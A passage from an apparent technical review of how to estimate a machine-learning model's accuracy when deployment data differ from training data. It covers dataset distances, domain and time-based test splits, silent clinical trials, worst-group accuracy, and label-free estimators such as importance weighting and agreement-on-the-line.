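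Zhao and Cao instead propose R-divergence, a distance that depends on the model. They train one model on the two datasets mixed together and take the difference between its errors on each. Two datasets may therefore be the same for one kind of model and different for another. For a classifier, R-divergence requires labels from both datasets, so it cannot replace a divergence computed from unlabelled inputs.

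### Does a larger distance mean a larger drop?

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested whether distances between datasets can predict a model's accuracy. For 12 kinds of network trained on ImageNet, they measured several distances between the original pictures and shifted ones, mostly using the features in the network's second-to-last layer. They then fitted a straight line that converts a distance into a drop in accuracy, using artificial shifts such as blur and other corruptions added by a program. They tested the line on other types of artificial shift and on natural shifts, which come from the way people collected the pictures. The natural shifts included the new ImageNet pictures of Recht and colleagues, video frames and sketches.

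The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy, in percentage points. The method in the last row uses only the network's average confidence in its answers, not a distance.

| Prediction based on | New artificial shifts | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming no drop | 33 | 23 |
| Classifier that tells the datasets apart | under 7.6 | no significant improvement on 23 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | over 9.2 |
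| MMD | under 7.6 | 10 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 |

On artificial shifts, the Fréchet distance predicted the drop in accuracy as well as any method in the study. On natural shifts, no distance did better than average confidence. MMD came closest, with less than half the error of assuming no drop, but its average error of 10 points is too large for most decisions about a model. The best method on natural shifts had an error of 5 points and used the change in the network's confidence instead of a distance between datasets.

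A single line can predict accuracy from distance only if equal distances change accuracy by about the same amount. The clinic example contradicts this. Moving from 80% older patients to 30% is a total variation distance of 0.5 and lowers the model's accuracy by 12.5 points, while moving from 80% to 100% is a distance of 0.2 and raises it by 5 points. A change of 0.5 in the share of patients who arrive in the morning might not affect accuracy at all. Shifts made by the same kind of program may be similar enough for one line to fit.

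Guillory and colleagues leave open whether the fault is in the distances or in the artificial shifts they used to fit the line. When they fitted the line on natural shifts instead, every distance gave better predictions for ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. But all of these predictions were still clearly worse than those from average confidence, which were themselves off by 48 points. In this test, better examples of past shifts helped but did not make the distances reliable. All the networks were ImageNet classifiers, so the result may differ for tables or text.

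The strength of a shift did predict worst-group accuracy in the later *DeconDTN-Toolkit* experiments, but the researchers knew the kind of shift and set its strength themselves. A developer with unlabelled deployment data knows neither the kind of shift nor its strength.

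## Which test sets give estimates closer to deployment accuracy?

Developers rarely have many labelled examples from Q before deployment, but they can choose test data that differ from the training data in the way the deployment data will. For example, they can test a model meant for new hospitals on records from a hospital that supplied no training data, and a model that will run next year on the most recent year of records.

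Which test set gives the closest estimate depends on what will be new in deployment. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the deployment distribution defines the population to which a claim about a deployed system applies. In its main example, a self-driving car's safety record from certain roads in certain weather supports claims about those conditions, and any wider claim needs more evidence. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from four decades, mostly on language technology, and concludes that no way of splitting data is right for every purpose.

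| Test set | Deployment question |
|---|---|
| Random split | How accurate is the model on more data from the same sources and period? |
| Whole domains held out | How accurate is it at a new hospital, camera or user of the same kind? |
| Latest data held out | How accurate is it on the same sources later on? |
| External validation | How accurate is the finished model at one particular new site? |
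| Worst-group accuracy | How low can accuracy go if the mix of known groups changes? |
| Stress test | Does the model still work under one particular change? |
| Split built to be hard | How much does accuracy suffer on examples unlike the training data? |

### Holding out whole domains

Developers should split their data by whatever will be new in deployment. All of a patient's records belong on one side of the split if the model will be used on new patients at the same hospitals, and all of a hospital's records do if it will be used at new hospitals. In the iWildCam data, for instance, Koh and colleagues divided 323 cameras so that the training, validation and test photos come from separate groups of cameras.

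Deployment data can differ from training data in several ways at once. In FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, the test images come from later years than the training images but from the same regions of the world. Koh and colleagues found that the model's accuracy differed between regions only on images from the later years. Testing separately on new years and on each region would have missed this, so they recommend testing on the combination of shifts that will occur in practice.

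Holding out domains leaves less data for training. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation reduces this loss. With five hospitals, the developers train five models, each on four hospitals, and test each model on the remaining hospital. They then train the final model on all five. The five test accuracies also show how much accuracy varies between hospitals.

### Finding a phone in a mine

*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in two German mines, using test data that became progressively more like deployment. GPS does not work underground, but ore distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an ordinary smartphone can record the distortion. The researchers trained neural networks to recognize from a few seconds of these readings which stretch of tunnel a walker was in and which direction the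 walker was going. The first site, an old silver mine, had 95 combinations of place and direction.

Platte and colleagues trained 112 configurations, each a particular choice of inputs and settings, under three ways of splitting the recordings. They measured macro precision, which is the share of a model's predictions of each place that are right, averaged over all places.

| Source of the validation data | Median precision of the 112 configurations |
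|---|---|
| A random share of the same recordings | 0.992 |
| A phone that supplied no training data | 0.797 |
| A person who supplied no training data, with a phone that supplied none either | 0.532 |

Platte and colleagues also compared each configuration's scores across test sets. The score on the random split was higher than the score on the new phone by a median of 0.143, and higher than the score on the new person by a median of 0.413. These paired gaps are smaller than the differences between the medians in the table, 0.195 and 0.460, because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. The paired gaps better measure how much the random split overstates a typical configuration's score. Part of the overstatement comes from leakage, since the networks read overlapping stretches of the same recording.

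The random split was also a poor guide to which configuration to choose. Its rank correlation was 0.33 with the new-phone test and 0.30 with the new-person test, and these weak correlations came entirely from 16 configurations that used only the total strength of the field and scored near zero on every test. Among the other 96, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, they were −0.56 and −0.65, so a developer who picked the top scorer would probably have done worse than one who picked at random. The new-phone and new-person tests ranked the same 96 configurations much more similarly, with a correlation of 0.82.

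One reason for the reversal is that some configurations also received the phone's tilt and heading, which helped only on familiar recordings. In the silver mine, adding these to the three components of the magnetic field raised precision by a median of 0.167 on the random split, but lowered it by 0.087 on a new phone and by 0.049 on a new person. The tilt probably helped the network recognize a particular walk, which doesn't help with anyone else's.

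The pattern was the same in a former uranium mine, where the best model scored 0.999 on the random split, 0.826 on a new phone and 0.611 on a new person. But only two people recorded in each mine, so every "new person" score depends on very few people. Platte and colleagues use the drop to show that a change of person matters, not to estimate how well a model would do on the next person.

### The same models 34 months later

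Platte and colleagues returned to the silver mine 34 months after the original recordings and tested the old networks without retraining them. They used a phone model that had not been on sale during the first campaign, and the walker was the person whose recordings they had held out of training. Results from a later test like this can be hard to interpret.

For the networks that used the three components of the field and had been validated on the new person, median precision had been 0.656. On the return visit it was 0.187, an apparent loss of 47 points. About half of that loss arose because the team could reach only 42 of the 95 combinations of place and direction, and the other 53 counted as zero in the average. Over the 42 alone, precision was 0.422.

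Some of the remaining 23 points came from the labels. The mine no longer had its numbered markers, so Platte and colleagues reconstructed their positions from plans and landmarks, which moved the boundaries between neighbouring stretches. When they counted a neighbouring stretch as correct, precision rose to 0.636, 2 points below the original score. This scoring is too generous, because random guessing would produce about half the gain. The true loss from the new phone, the passage of time and changes in the field is between 2 and 23 points, and Platte and colleagues defend only the 23-point figure.

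Leaving out the unreachable places can also hide errors. One family of networks assigned more than 40% of its predictions to places that the team never visited. Those predictions don't count against the precision of any visited place, so one of these networks scored 0.355, slightly better than some rivals, even though its overall accuracy was 23% and theirs was about 31%. If a test set lacks some of the categories a model can predict, developers should report how often the model predicts those categories.

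Stricter data splits gave more realistic estimates but did not produce models that performed well for longer. On the return visit, the median precision over the 42 combinations was 0.333 for configurations trained under the random split, 0.342 with a phone held out and 0.343 with a person held out. These differences are smaller than the effect of a training setting that also varied between the groups.

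### How many domains are enough?

Suppose a developer tests a model at five hospitals with thousands of images each, and its accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 8 points. The margin around the average for a sixth hospital is

t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where s is the standard deviation and k the number of hospitals. Under the square root, the 1 stands for the sixth hospital's own departure from the average, and the 1/k for the error in an average of only k hospitals. The factor t replaces the usual 1.96 because s is itself an estimate from a few numbers. For five hospitals t is 2.78, so the 95% margin is 2.78 × 8 × √1.2, or about 24 points. If the average is 75%, the forecast for the sixth hospital runs from 51% to 99%.

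| Hospitals tested | Margin for the average hospital, in points | Margin for the next hospital, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±20 | ±40 |
| 5 | ±10 | ±24 |
| 10 | ±5.7 | ±19 |
| 20 | ±3.7 | ±17 |
| 50 | ±2.3 | ±16 |

Testing on more images from each hospital only slightly narrows the margin of error for accuracy at a new hospital. If the hospitals' true accuracies average 75% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and each hospital supplies 100 test images, sampling noise raises the observed standard deviation to about 9.1 points and the margin to about 28. With a million images per hospital, the margin is still 24 points. Testing at more hospitals helps, but the margin never falls below about 16 points because the model's true accuracy varies between hospitals. The developers could reduce it further only by making the model's accuracy more consistent across hospitals or by finding out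 what distinguishes the hospitals where it does badly.

The formula assumes that accuracies follow a normal distribution, and five accuracies are too few to confirm this. A cruder argument avoids this assumption. If the six hospitals are a random draw from the same population, the model is equally likely to do worst at any of them, so the chance that its accuracy at the sixth is lower than at all five the developer tested is one in six. Reducing that chance to 5% requires 19 tested hospitals. Both arguments fail if the five are university hospitals and the sixth is a small rural one.

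Many large datasets are small if we count sources, such as hospitals, instead of examples. Camelyon17, in the WILDS collection, has 455,954 tumour images, but its standard split tests on only one of five hospitals, so the test results can't be used to estimate how much accuracy varies between hospitals. The code completion dataset in WILDS has only 150,000 examples, but they come from 8,421 repositories.

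Accuracy also varies between training runs, and developers usually deploy the result of only one. Platte and colleagues trained one configuration 77 times. In 34 runs, training collapsed and the network predicted the same place whatever the readings. The average over all 77 runs was still far above guessing, so the configuration would have passed a test based on the average. The researchers therefore judge a configuration by its 5% quantile, the score that only one run in twenty falls below. A safe estimate of this quantile takes at least 59 runs. With 59, the chance that none falls among the worst 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%, so the lowest score is very likely at or below the quantile.

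### Choosing a model without seeing its deployment domain

Developers also need validation data to choose between models and settings, and researchers disagree about whether these data should come from the training domains or from new ones.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three ways to choose a model. The first uses held-out data from the training domains, which assumes that the deployment data will be similar. The second is leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, which assumes that the training and deployment domains are drawn from one population of domains. The third, the oracle, uses labelled data from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the oracle a valid benchmarking method, and they limited it to 20 evaluations per training method. They tested all three on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks in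 total. The table gives out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, in percent, for ordinary training on pooled data from the training domains.

| How they chose the settings | All seven collections | Colored MNIST | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 67.0 | 52.0 | 69.5 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 34.2 | 68.7 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.7 |

Validating on the training domains beat validating on a left-out domain by 3.2 points, but about 2.5 of those points came from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. It has only three domains, so setting one aside for testing and another for validation leaves only one to train on. On the other six datasets, the advantage was less than a point.

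Koh and colleagues took the opposite approach with WILDS. They chose settings on domains that appear in neither the training set nor the test set, and found that this gave OOD accuracy at least as high as validation on the training domains. They suggest that the number of domains may explain the disagreement. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's collections have few domains, which can be as different as cartoons and photographs, whereas most WILDS datasets have dozens or thousands. They also note that the two teams used different procedures. The calculation for five hospitals supports the first explanation, since a score from one or two new domains is a noisy estimate of accuracy on the next.

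*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tried both methods on clinical data. It notes that validating on the training hospitals needs no outside data, but that it is unclear how well this measures out-of-distribution performance. In the experiments with a deliberately added shortcut, the shortcut's strength in the validation domain was between its strengths in the training and test domains. In practice, a developer cannot arrange this without knowing which shortcut will fail.

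The better choice of test set seems to depend on whether in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together across models. On the many image shifts where Miller and colleagues found a tight line between the two, held-out data from the training domains are plentiful and rank the models in nearly the right order. In the silver mine, the models' ranking on a random split did not predict their ranking on a new phone or person, but their ranking on a new phone predicted their ranking on a new person well. A developer with data from several domains can check which case applies by holding one domain out and comparing how a dozen models rank on it with how they rank on held-out data from the training domains.

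With any method, picking the best of many models inflates the winner's validation score, so estimating deployment accuracy requires additional domains that weren't used to choose the model.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

Most deployed models predict events that happen after their training data end, but a random split does not test this. In a table of half-hourly electricity prices, for example, it can put one price in the training set and the next in the test set, which makes the test much easier than predicting next month's prices.

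For *TabReD* (2024), Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues examined 100 datasets commonly used to compare models for tabular data. In 53 of them the data may have drifted over time, but only 15 include the dates needed to split them by time. They therefore assembled eight datasets from industry, all with dates, for tasks such as predicting loan defaults, house prices and grocery delivery times.

Rubachev and colleagues compared three splits by time, each covering a different period, with three random splits of the same sizes, and trained each kind of model 15 times per split. Performance was worse on the later data and usually varied more between training runs. XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, clearly outperformed simple neural networks on random splits, but this lead shrank on six of the eight datasets when the test data came from a later period. They suspect that XGBoost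 is less robust to drift, or that on random splits it benefits from leakage between neighbouring dates.

Models that look up similar training rows before they predict had also done well in earlier comparisons, but were mediocre on the new datasets. This may be because old rows become less useful as the data drift. The new datasets also have many more variables, though, so the change of split may not be the only cause.

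The gap between the training and test periods should match the gap between training and use. If a bank retrains its model every three months, the test should cover the three months after the training data end. A test on data from two years later would understate the model's accuracy. Developers also have to choose which records to hold out for validation, because the most recent ones are the most useful for training as well. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), which uses the same eight datasets, proposes a split by time. Models chosen with it performed about as well as models chosen with a random split, and the results were more stable.

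A single later test period, like a single test hospital, is only one sample, so testing on several periods is better. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of change that happened in the past. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which a model's performance dropped when a hospital changed its patient record system. Testing on data from any year before the change would not have predicted that drop.

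### New sites and worst groups

External validation tests a finished model at a site that had no part in building it. Unlike a domain that the developers hold out themselves, an outside site usually has its own labels, its own way of choosing patients and a team that did not tune the model. Outside tests of Epic's sepsis model showed that these differences can matter a lot. The result is a good forecast for hospitals that resemble the test site, but a weaker guide for others because accuracy varies widely between hospitals.

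External test results from different sites don't show which of two products is better. Lin and colleagues describe this problem in California's public reports on self-driving cars, which list how often each company's cars had to hand control back to a human driver during testing. The companies choose their own vehicles, routes and test conditions, so a low rate may reflect easy roads. The state's motor vehicle agency does not present the reports as comparisons between companies, although readers have used them that way. Similarly, an AUC of 0.80 at one hospital and 0.75 at another could come from equally good products, so a buyer has to test both on the same patients to compare them.

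Reporting accuracy by group helps with a different uncertainty, which is how common each kind of case will be. If A_g is the model's accuracy on group g, and q_g is that group's share of the deployment data, then

A(Q) = Σ q_g × A_g

provided that accuracy within each group stays the same. The clinic with fewer older patients could have calculated its 77.5% from the two group accuracies, 95% and 70%, before it used the model on anybody. An average of shares can never be lower than its smallest member, so the worst-group accuracy, 70%, is a floor for every possible mix of these two groups.

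A model's accuracy in its worst group can be far below its average accuracy. On a WILDS dataset of online comments, a standard toxicity classifier was correct on 92.2% of comments overall but only 56.0% in the worst demographic group. Training that gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%.

The lowest group score is unreliable when the groups are small. If a model is truly 90% accurate on each of ten groups, and the test has 100 examples of each, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 85% on average, by chance alone. Developers therefore need enough examples in every group. The lowest score also doesn't account for groups missing from the test, or for changes within a group, such as a new scanner for the younger patients.

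### Does doing well on one shift predict doing well on another?

Developers can use a stress test, such as a set of blurred photographs, to help estimate deployment accuracy if they know how often the tested condition occurs in deployment. They can then treat the affected examples as one more group in the formula for A(Q). Accuracy on the stress test alone does not estimate deployment accuracy, because the test's examples are far more extreme or more uniform than the deployment data.

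Koh and colleagues warn against treating a good result on one stress test as evidence of general robustness. They cite evidence that models can withstand artificial corruptions of images but not the shift to a new dataset, and that a training method that helps on a standard image collection can consistently hurt performance on satellite images.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* studied this question for language models. The task was to judge how two sentences are related, for example whether the second follows from the first. Researchers at ETH Zürich, Mila and McGill University trained seven models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on a few examples from one dataset and tested them on seven other datasets. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples from the SNLI dataset. Guessing gives 50%.

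| Model | SNLI (ID) | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 69.6 |

OPT and OLMo2 look about equally robust on MNLI. OPT is 16 points better on SciTail, but on PAWS it does no better than guessing and OLMo2 is 20 points ahead. A developer who tested on only one of these sets could have judged the models equally robust or either one better, depending on the set.

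The researchers corrected the OOD scores for ID accuracy, compared them across the stages of each model's training, and found no consistent pattern. Scores on two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models did not show stronger agreement. The researchers recommend using several OOD test sets for any claim about generalization. The study covers one task and very small training sets, and it compares stages of training within a model, so it does not show how well one OOD set would rank several finished models. Still, its result means that a score on a convenient OOD set is weak evidence about a different Q.

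### Splits built to be hard

When a dataset has no dates or domain labels, developers can create a shift by choosing test examples that are unlike the training examples. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) collects 31 ways of splitting data in one program. The methods that make hard splits first convert each example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples are close together. Some then cluster the examples and hold out whole clusters. Others hold out the examples furthest from the centre of the data, or divide the data where the two sides have least in common.

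Some real tasks resemble such a split. Larson and Shah give the example of drug discovery. Chemists want predictions for new kinds of molecule, but their datasets contain many close relatives of the same molecule, so they hold out all the molecules that share a core structure. Because molecules with different cores are often still similar, later researchers recommended holding out clusters of similar molecules instead.

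Larson and Shah measured the effect with balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. On a dataset of questions labeled by the type of answer they ask for, a standard classifier scored 87.2% on a random split and 51.1% on the hardest split. Across five text datasets, the hardest split lowered the score by 16 to 36 points, and the method that produced the hardest split varied by dataset.

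A test set can differ greatly from the training set without being harder. On SST-2, a set of film review sentences labelled positive or negative, one splitting method produced training and test sets that a classifier could tell apart almost perfectly (AUC 0.995), but the sentiment model's accuracy did not drop. The two sets differed mainly in sentence length, which averaged 7 words in training and 15 in the test set, and the model was about equally accurate on short and long sentences.

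A hard split can make a model look worse than it will be in use, because it fills the test set with unusual examples and removes similar ones from the training set. If such examples make up 2% of the deployment data, a test set made only of them gives them fifty times the weight they have in deployment. The tested model will also differ from the deployed one if developers follow Larson and Shah's advice to train the final version on all the data, including the unusual examples.

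With so many ways to select a test set, developers can also get nearly any score they want. On a collection of 400,000 scanned documents, the same image network scored 90.6% on a random split, 66.3% when Larson and Shah held out whole clusters, and 94.7% when they tested on the most typical documents. They recommend publishing the random-split score next to any other, along with the selection method, its settings and the random seeds.

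## Can accuracy be estimated from deployment data with few or no labels?

The direct way to measure a deployed model's accuracy is to draw a random sample of the cases it has handled, have experts label them, and count its right answers. The calculation is the same as for a held-out test set, but the examples come from Q, so the expected score is A(Q). If the model is right on 85% of 400 labelled cases, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400), or about 1.8 points, and the 95% interval is 85% plus or minus 3.5 points. By comparison, estimating accuracy at a sixth hospital from tests at five others left a margin of 24 points.

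The margin of error depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on how many cases the model has handled, so a small clinic and a national chain need about the same number of labels. The margin is 7 points with 100 labels and 1.7 with 1,600. But 400 labels can be too few to measure accuracy on rare cases. If 2% of patients have the disease, a sample of 400 contains about eight of them, which is too few to estimate well how many sick patients the model misses.

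Unlabelled cases can make the estimate somewhat more precise. Prediction-powered inference starts with a guess g, for every case, of the chance that the model is right. The guess could be the model's own confidence. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

estimate = (average of g over all cases) + (average of c − g over the labelled cases)

The two averages of g have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and the estimate is unbiased however bad a guess g is. A bad guess only widens the margin of error. If a suitably scaled g has a correlation of 0.5 with c, the margin for 400 labels falls from 3.5 points to 3.0, the same as for 533 labels without g.

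### Labels for some cases only

All of this requires a random sample, and the labels collected in ordinary use are rarely random. Suppose a bank's model flags 1,000 of 100,000 payments as fraud. Investigators check all 1,000 and find that 300 are fraudulent. They also check 1,000 random unflagged payments and find that 990 are legitimate. The model was right on 1,290 of the 2,000 labelled payments, or 64.5%. But each unflagged payment in the sample represents 99 unflagged payments, so the model's estimated accuracy is (300 + 990 × 99) / 100,000, or 98.3%.

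The general rule is to weight each labelled case by the inverse of its probability of getting a label. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) combines this rule with the correction above, both when that probability is known and when the developers have to estimate it. Weighting doesn't help if the probability is zero for some cases, as when a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

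Labels also arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company may confirm a fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback, and that a loan default may come months after the lending decision. The first labels to arrive can be misleading. Six months after a bank issues a batch of three-year loans, the only ones with a known outcome are those whose borrowers defaulted or repaid early. Leest and colleagues left the most recent loans out of their data because of this problem.

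### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model runs on real cases as they come in, but decision-makers don't see its output. The cases therefore come from the deployment distribution Q, and the output cannot influence the labels, whereas Epic's live sepsis alerts may have influenced theirs.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney to predict which kidneys would need surgery. On a random 20% of the original data, its AUC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, the researchers recorded its predictions for 150 new patients, whose doctors treated them as usual. The AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney.

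The new patients were younger, and a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format, which was JPEG for the original images and PNG for the new ones. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs first, the AUC rose to 0.84. The random split could not have revealed this because its training and test images had the same format.

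The researchers had used the same patients to find the fault, so the 0.84 is not an independent estimate. They therefore retrained the model on both datasets and ran a second silent trial with 202 patients, where the AUC was 0.92. The model flagged 99% of the kidneys that needed surgery, but also about half of those that did not.

According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, silent trials still lack formal guidance, and researchers vary widely in how they name and report them. A silent trial's results also describe only the period in which it ran, so developers have to keep measuring.

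### Watching accuracy over time

Checking accuracy regularly takes more labels than checking it once. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers ran a model silently at a London children's hospital for six months and scored it each month, on a total of 1,052 admissions, or about 175 a month. For a model with 85% accuracy, each monthly score would have a margin of error of 5.3 points, so a fall of 3 points could easily go unnoticed.

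Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Consider a team that knows the old accuracy precisely and raises an alarm whenever a monthly check's 95% interval excludes it. Even if the accuracy never changes, twelve independent checks will produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years (1 − 0.95¹²). Dividing the 5% error rate by twelve reduces this to about 5% of years, but it widens the margin of error for 400 labels from 3.5 points to 5.1.

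### Reweighting the old test set

A developer without deployment labels may still have a labelled test set from P and plenty of unlabelled inputs from Q. Importance weighting counts each test example more or less heavily, according to how common such inputs are in deployment. With p(x) and q(x) for the frequency of input x under P and Q, the weight is w(x) = q(x) / p(x), and

estimate of A(Q) = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × cᵢ

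This works because p(x) cancels. If a(x) is the chance that the model is right on input x, the average of w(x) × a(x) over P is the sum of p(x) × (q(x) / p(x)) × a(x). That simplifies to the sum of q(x) × a(x), which is A(Q). This assumes covariate shift, because otherwise a(x) could differ between P and Q.

Shimodaira (2000) applied these weights to training. Weighted training leads to the best model for the deployment data as the sample grows, but it can be unstable. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, applied the weights to validation and proved that the weighted score is almost unbiased for any model and any measure of error. In a simulation with 150 training points, choosing a model setting by ordinary validation gave an average squared error of 0.356 on shifted data. Choosing by weighted validation gave 0.077,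 and choosing by the true test error would have given 0.069.

The earlier model is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. Its test set has 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones, but half of the deployment cases are hard. To correct for this, each easy case gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and each hard case a weight of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The 855 right answers on easy cases then count as 475 and the 60 on hard cases as 300, so the estimate is 775 / 1,000, or 77.5%, which is the model's accuracy in deployment. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because half of the total weight now rests on only 100 hard cases.

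The effective sample size is the number of unweighted examples that would give about the same precision:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

The effective sample size gives only an approximate margin of error. Here the margin is 4.9 points, compared with 4.3 points for 360 ordinary examples, because the 100 hard cases get half the weight in the estimate and the model's correctness varies most on them. If 90% of the deployment cases were hard, the effective sample size would be only about 120.

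In practice, developers do not know p(x) and q(x), but they can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs. If d(x) is its estimated probability that x comes from deployment, and the two samples are equally large, the weight is d(x) / (1 − d(x)). The accuracy estimate becomes unreliable when the classifier tells the sources apart almost perfectly, as Zech and colleagues' network did with X-rays from two hospital systems, because nearly every test case then has a weight close to zero and the few exceptions determine the estimate.

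Importance weighting also fails when deployment includes kinds of cases that are missing from the test set. Suppose 40% of deployment cases are easy, 40% are hard, and 20% come from a new scanner. The easy and hard cases contribute 0.4 × 95% + 0.4 × 60%, or 62 points. Overall accuracy is between 62% and 82%, depending on the model's accuracy on the new scanner's cases, and reweighting the old cases can't narrow this range. If the developers rescale the weights to average 1, as is common, they get 77.5% again and may not notice that the estimate leaves out a fifth of deployment cases.

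This estimate is wrong if the correct labels for the same inputs change. In the original example with half hard cases, suppose doctors adopt a new definition of the disease and the model's accuracy on hard cases falls from 60% to 40%. Its deployment accuracy is then 67.5%, but importance weighting still gives 77.5% because the inputs have not changed.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

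No method can avoid this problem by using the unlabelled data more cleverly. A model might be right on 9,000 of 10,000 unlabelled scans. If the correct diagnosis were different for 3,000 of those 9,000, the model would be right on only 6,000, but the scans would be identical. A method that uses only the old labelled data and the new scans would have the same input in both cases, so it would give the same estimate. An estimate of 75% would be 15 points off in either case, and any other estimate would be further off in one of them. More unlabelled scans wouldn't help.

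Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a more general result. Even with perfect knowledge of P and of the deployment inputs, one can work out the accuracy of every classifier only if just one relation between inputs and labels is possible in deployment. If two are possible, some classifier will agree with one more than with the other, so its accuracy depends on which is true. Every method therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, stated or not.

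Two common assumptions can each be enough to estimate accuracy without labels, but the estimates can differ. In the earlier example of faulty machines, a model reports a fault whenever it detects a rattle, and 24% of the machines in the training data rattle. Suppose that in deployment only 11.4% do, and nobody has checked which machines are faulty.

| Assumption | Faulty machines | Model's accuracy | Share of alarms that are real |
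|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift: faults are rarer, but faulty machines rattle as often as before | 2% | 89.8% | 14% |
| Covariate shift: rattles are rarer, but a rattle means a fault as often as before | 12% | 91.5% | 67% |

Under label shift, 80% of faulty machines and 10% of the others still rattle, so solving 0.8 × f + 0.1 × (1 − f) = 0.114 gives the share f of faulty machines as 2%. Under covariate shift, two thirds of rattling machines are still faulty. The two accuracies are close, but the difference in the last column would matter a great deal to a maintenance team. Finding out which row applies, if either does, requires opening a few of the rattling machines.

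Accuracy can fall even when the distribution of inputs stays the same. In one such example, from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), random errors corrupt the deployment labels, so a classifier that was previously always right has a fixed lower accuracy. This lower accuracy is easy to estimate from a small labelled sample because it is a single rate.

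Predicting a set of labels that is guaranteed to usually contain the right one does not solve the problem either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that without deployment labels, a guarantee that holds under every possible shift requires the sets to include labels that are unnecessary under the actual shift.

### Estimates from confidence and agreement

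Some assumption is unavoidable, so researchers have looked for ones that often hold. A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability, and the highest is its confidence. If the classifier is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level, its average confidence equals its accuracy. But neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar data.

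Average thresholded confidence, a method that Garg and colleagues proposed, estimates deployment accuracy as the share of deployment cases with confidence above a threshold. Developers choose the threshold so that the share of test examples above it equals the test accuracy. If a model is right on 90% of the test examples, and 90% of all test examples have a confidence above 0.72, the threshold is 0.72. If 78% of deployment cases are above 0.72, the estimated deployment accuracy is 78%. The method assumes that the share above the threshold still equals the accuracy after the data shift.

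Garg and colleagues proved that their method for estimating accuracy from unlabeled data works in a simple setting, where the model uses one perfectly reliable feature and one shortcut, and only the shortcut's reliability changes. If the reliable feature's range also shrinks, the method can overestimate accuracy. In experiments, its average error was 0.8 percentage points for new collections of ImageNet pictures and 2.7 points for satellite images from FMoW. On four datasets where classes contained kinds of object missing from the training data, the average error was higher, between 6.6 and 18.3 points.

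*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses several networks instead of one and measures how often two networks give the same answer, which takes no labels. When ID and OOD accuracy lie on a line across many networks, ID and OOD agreement do too, and the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept. The developers can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to convert a network's held-out accuracy into an estimate of its accuracy on Q.

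For the new ImageNet pictures collected by Recht and colleagues, the agreement line on the probit scale has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old pictures, which is a probit of 0.78. The line predicts a probit of 0.972 × 0.78 − 0.274, or about 0.49, on the new pictures, which is an accuracy of 69%. The measured accuracy was 67.0%.

The next table gives the average error, in percentage points, of three estimates. The agreement column is for a refined version of the method that also uses each network's own agreement with the others.

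| Deployment data | Agreement | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 pictures | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| FMoW: satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| RxRx1: cell images | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Camelyon17: tumours | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
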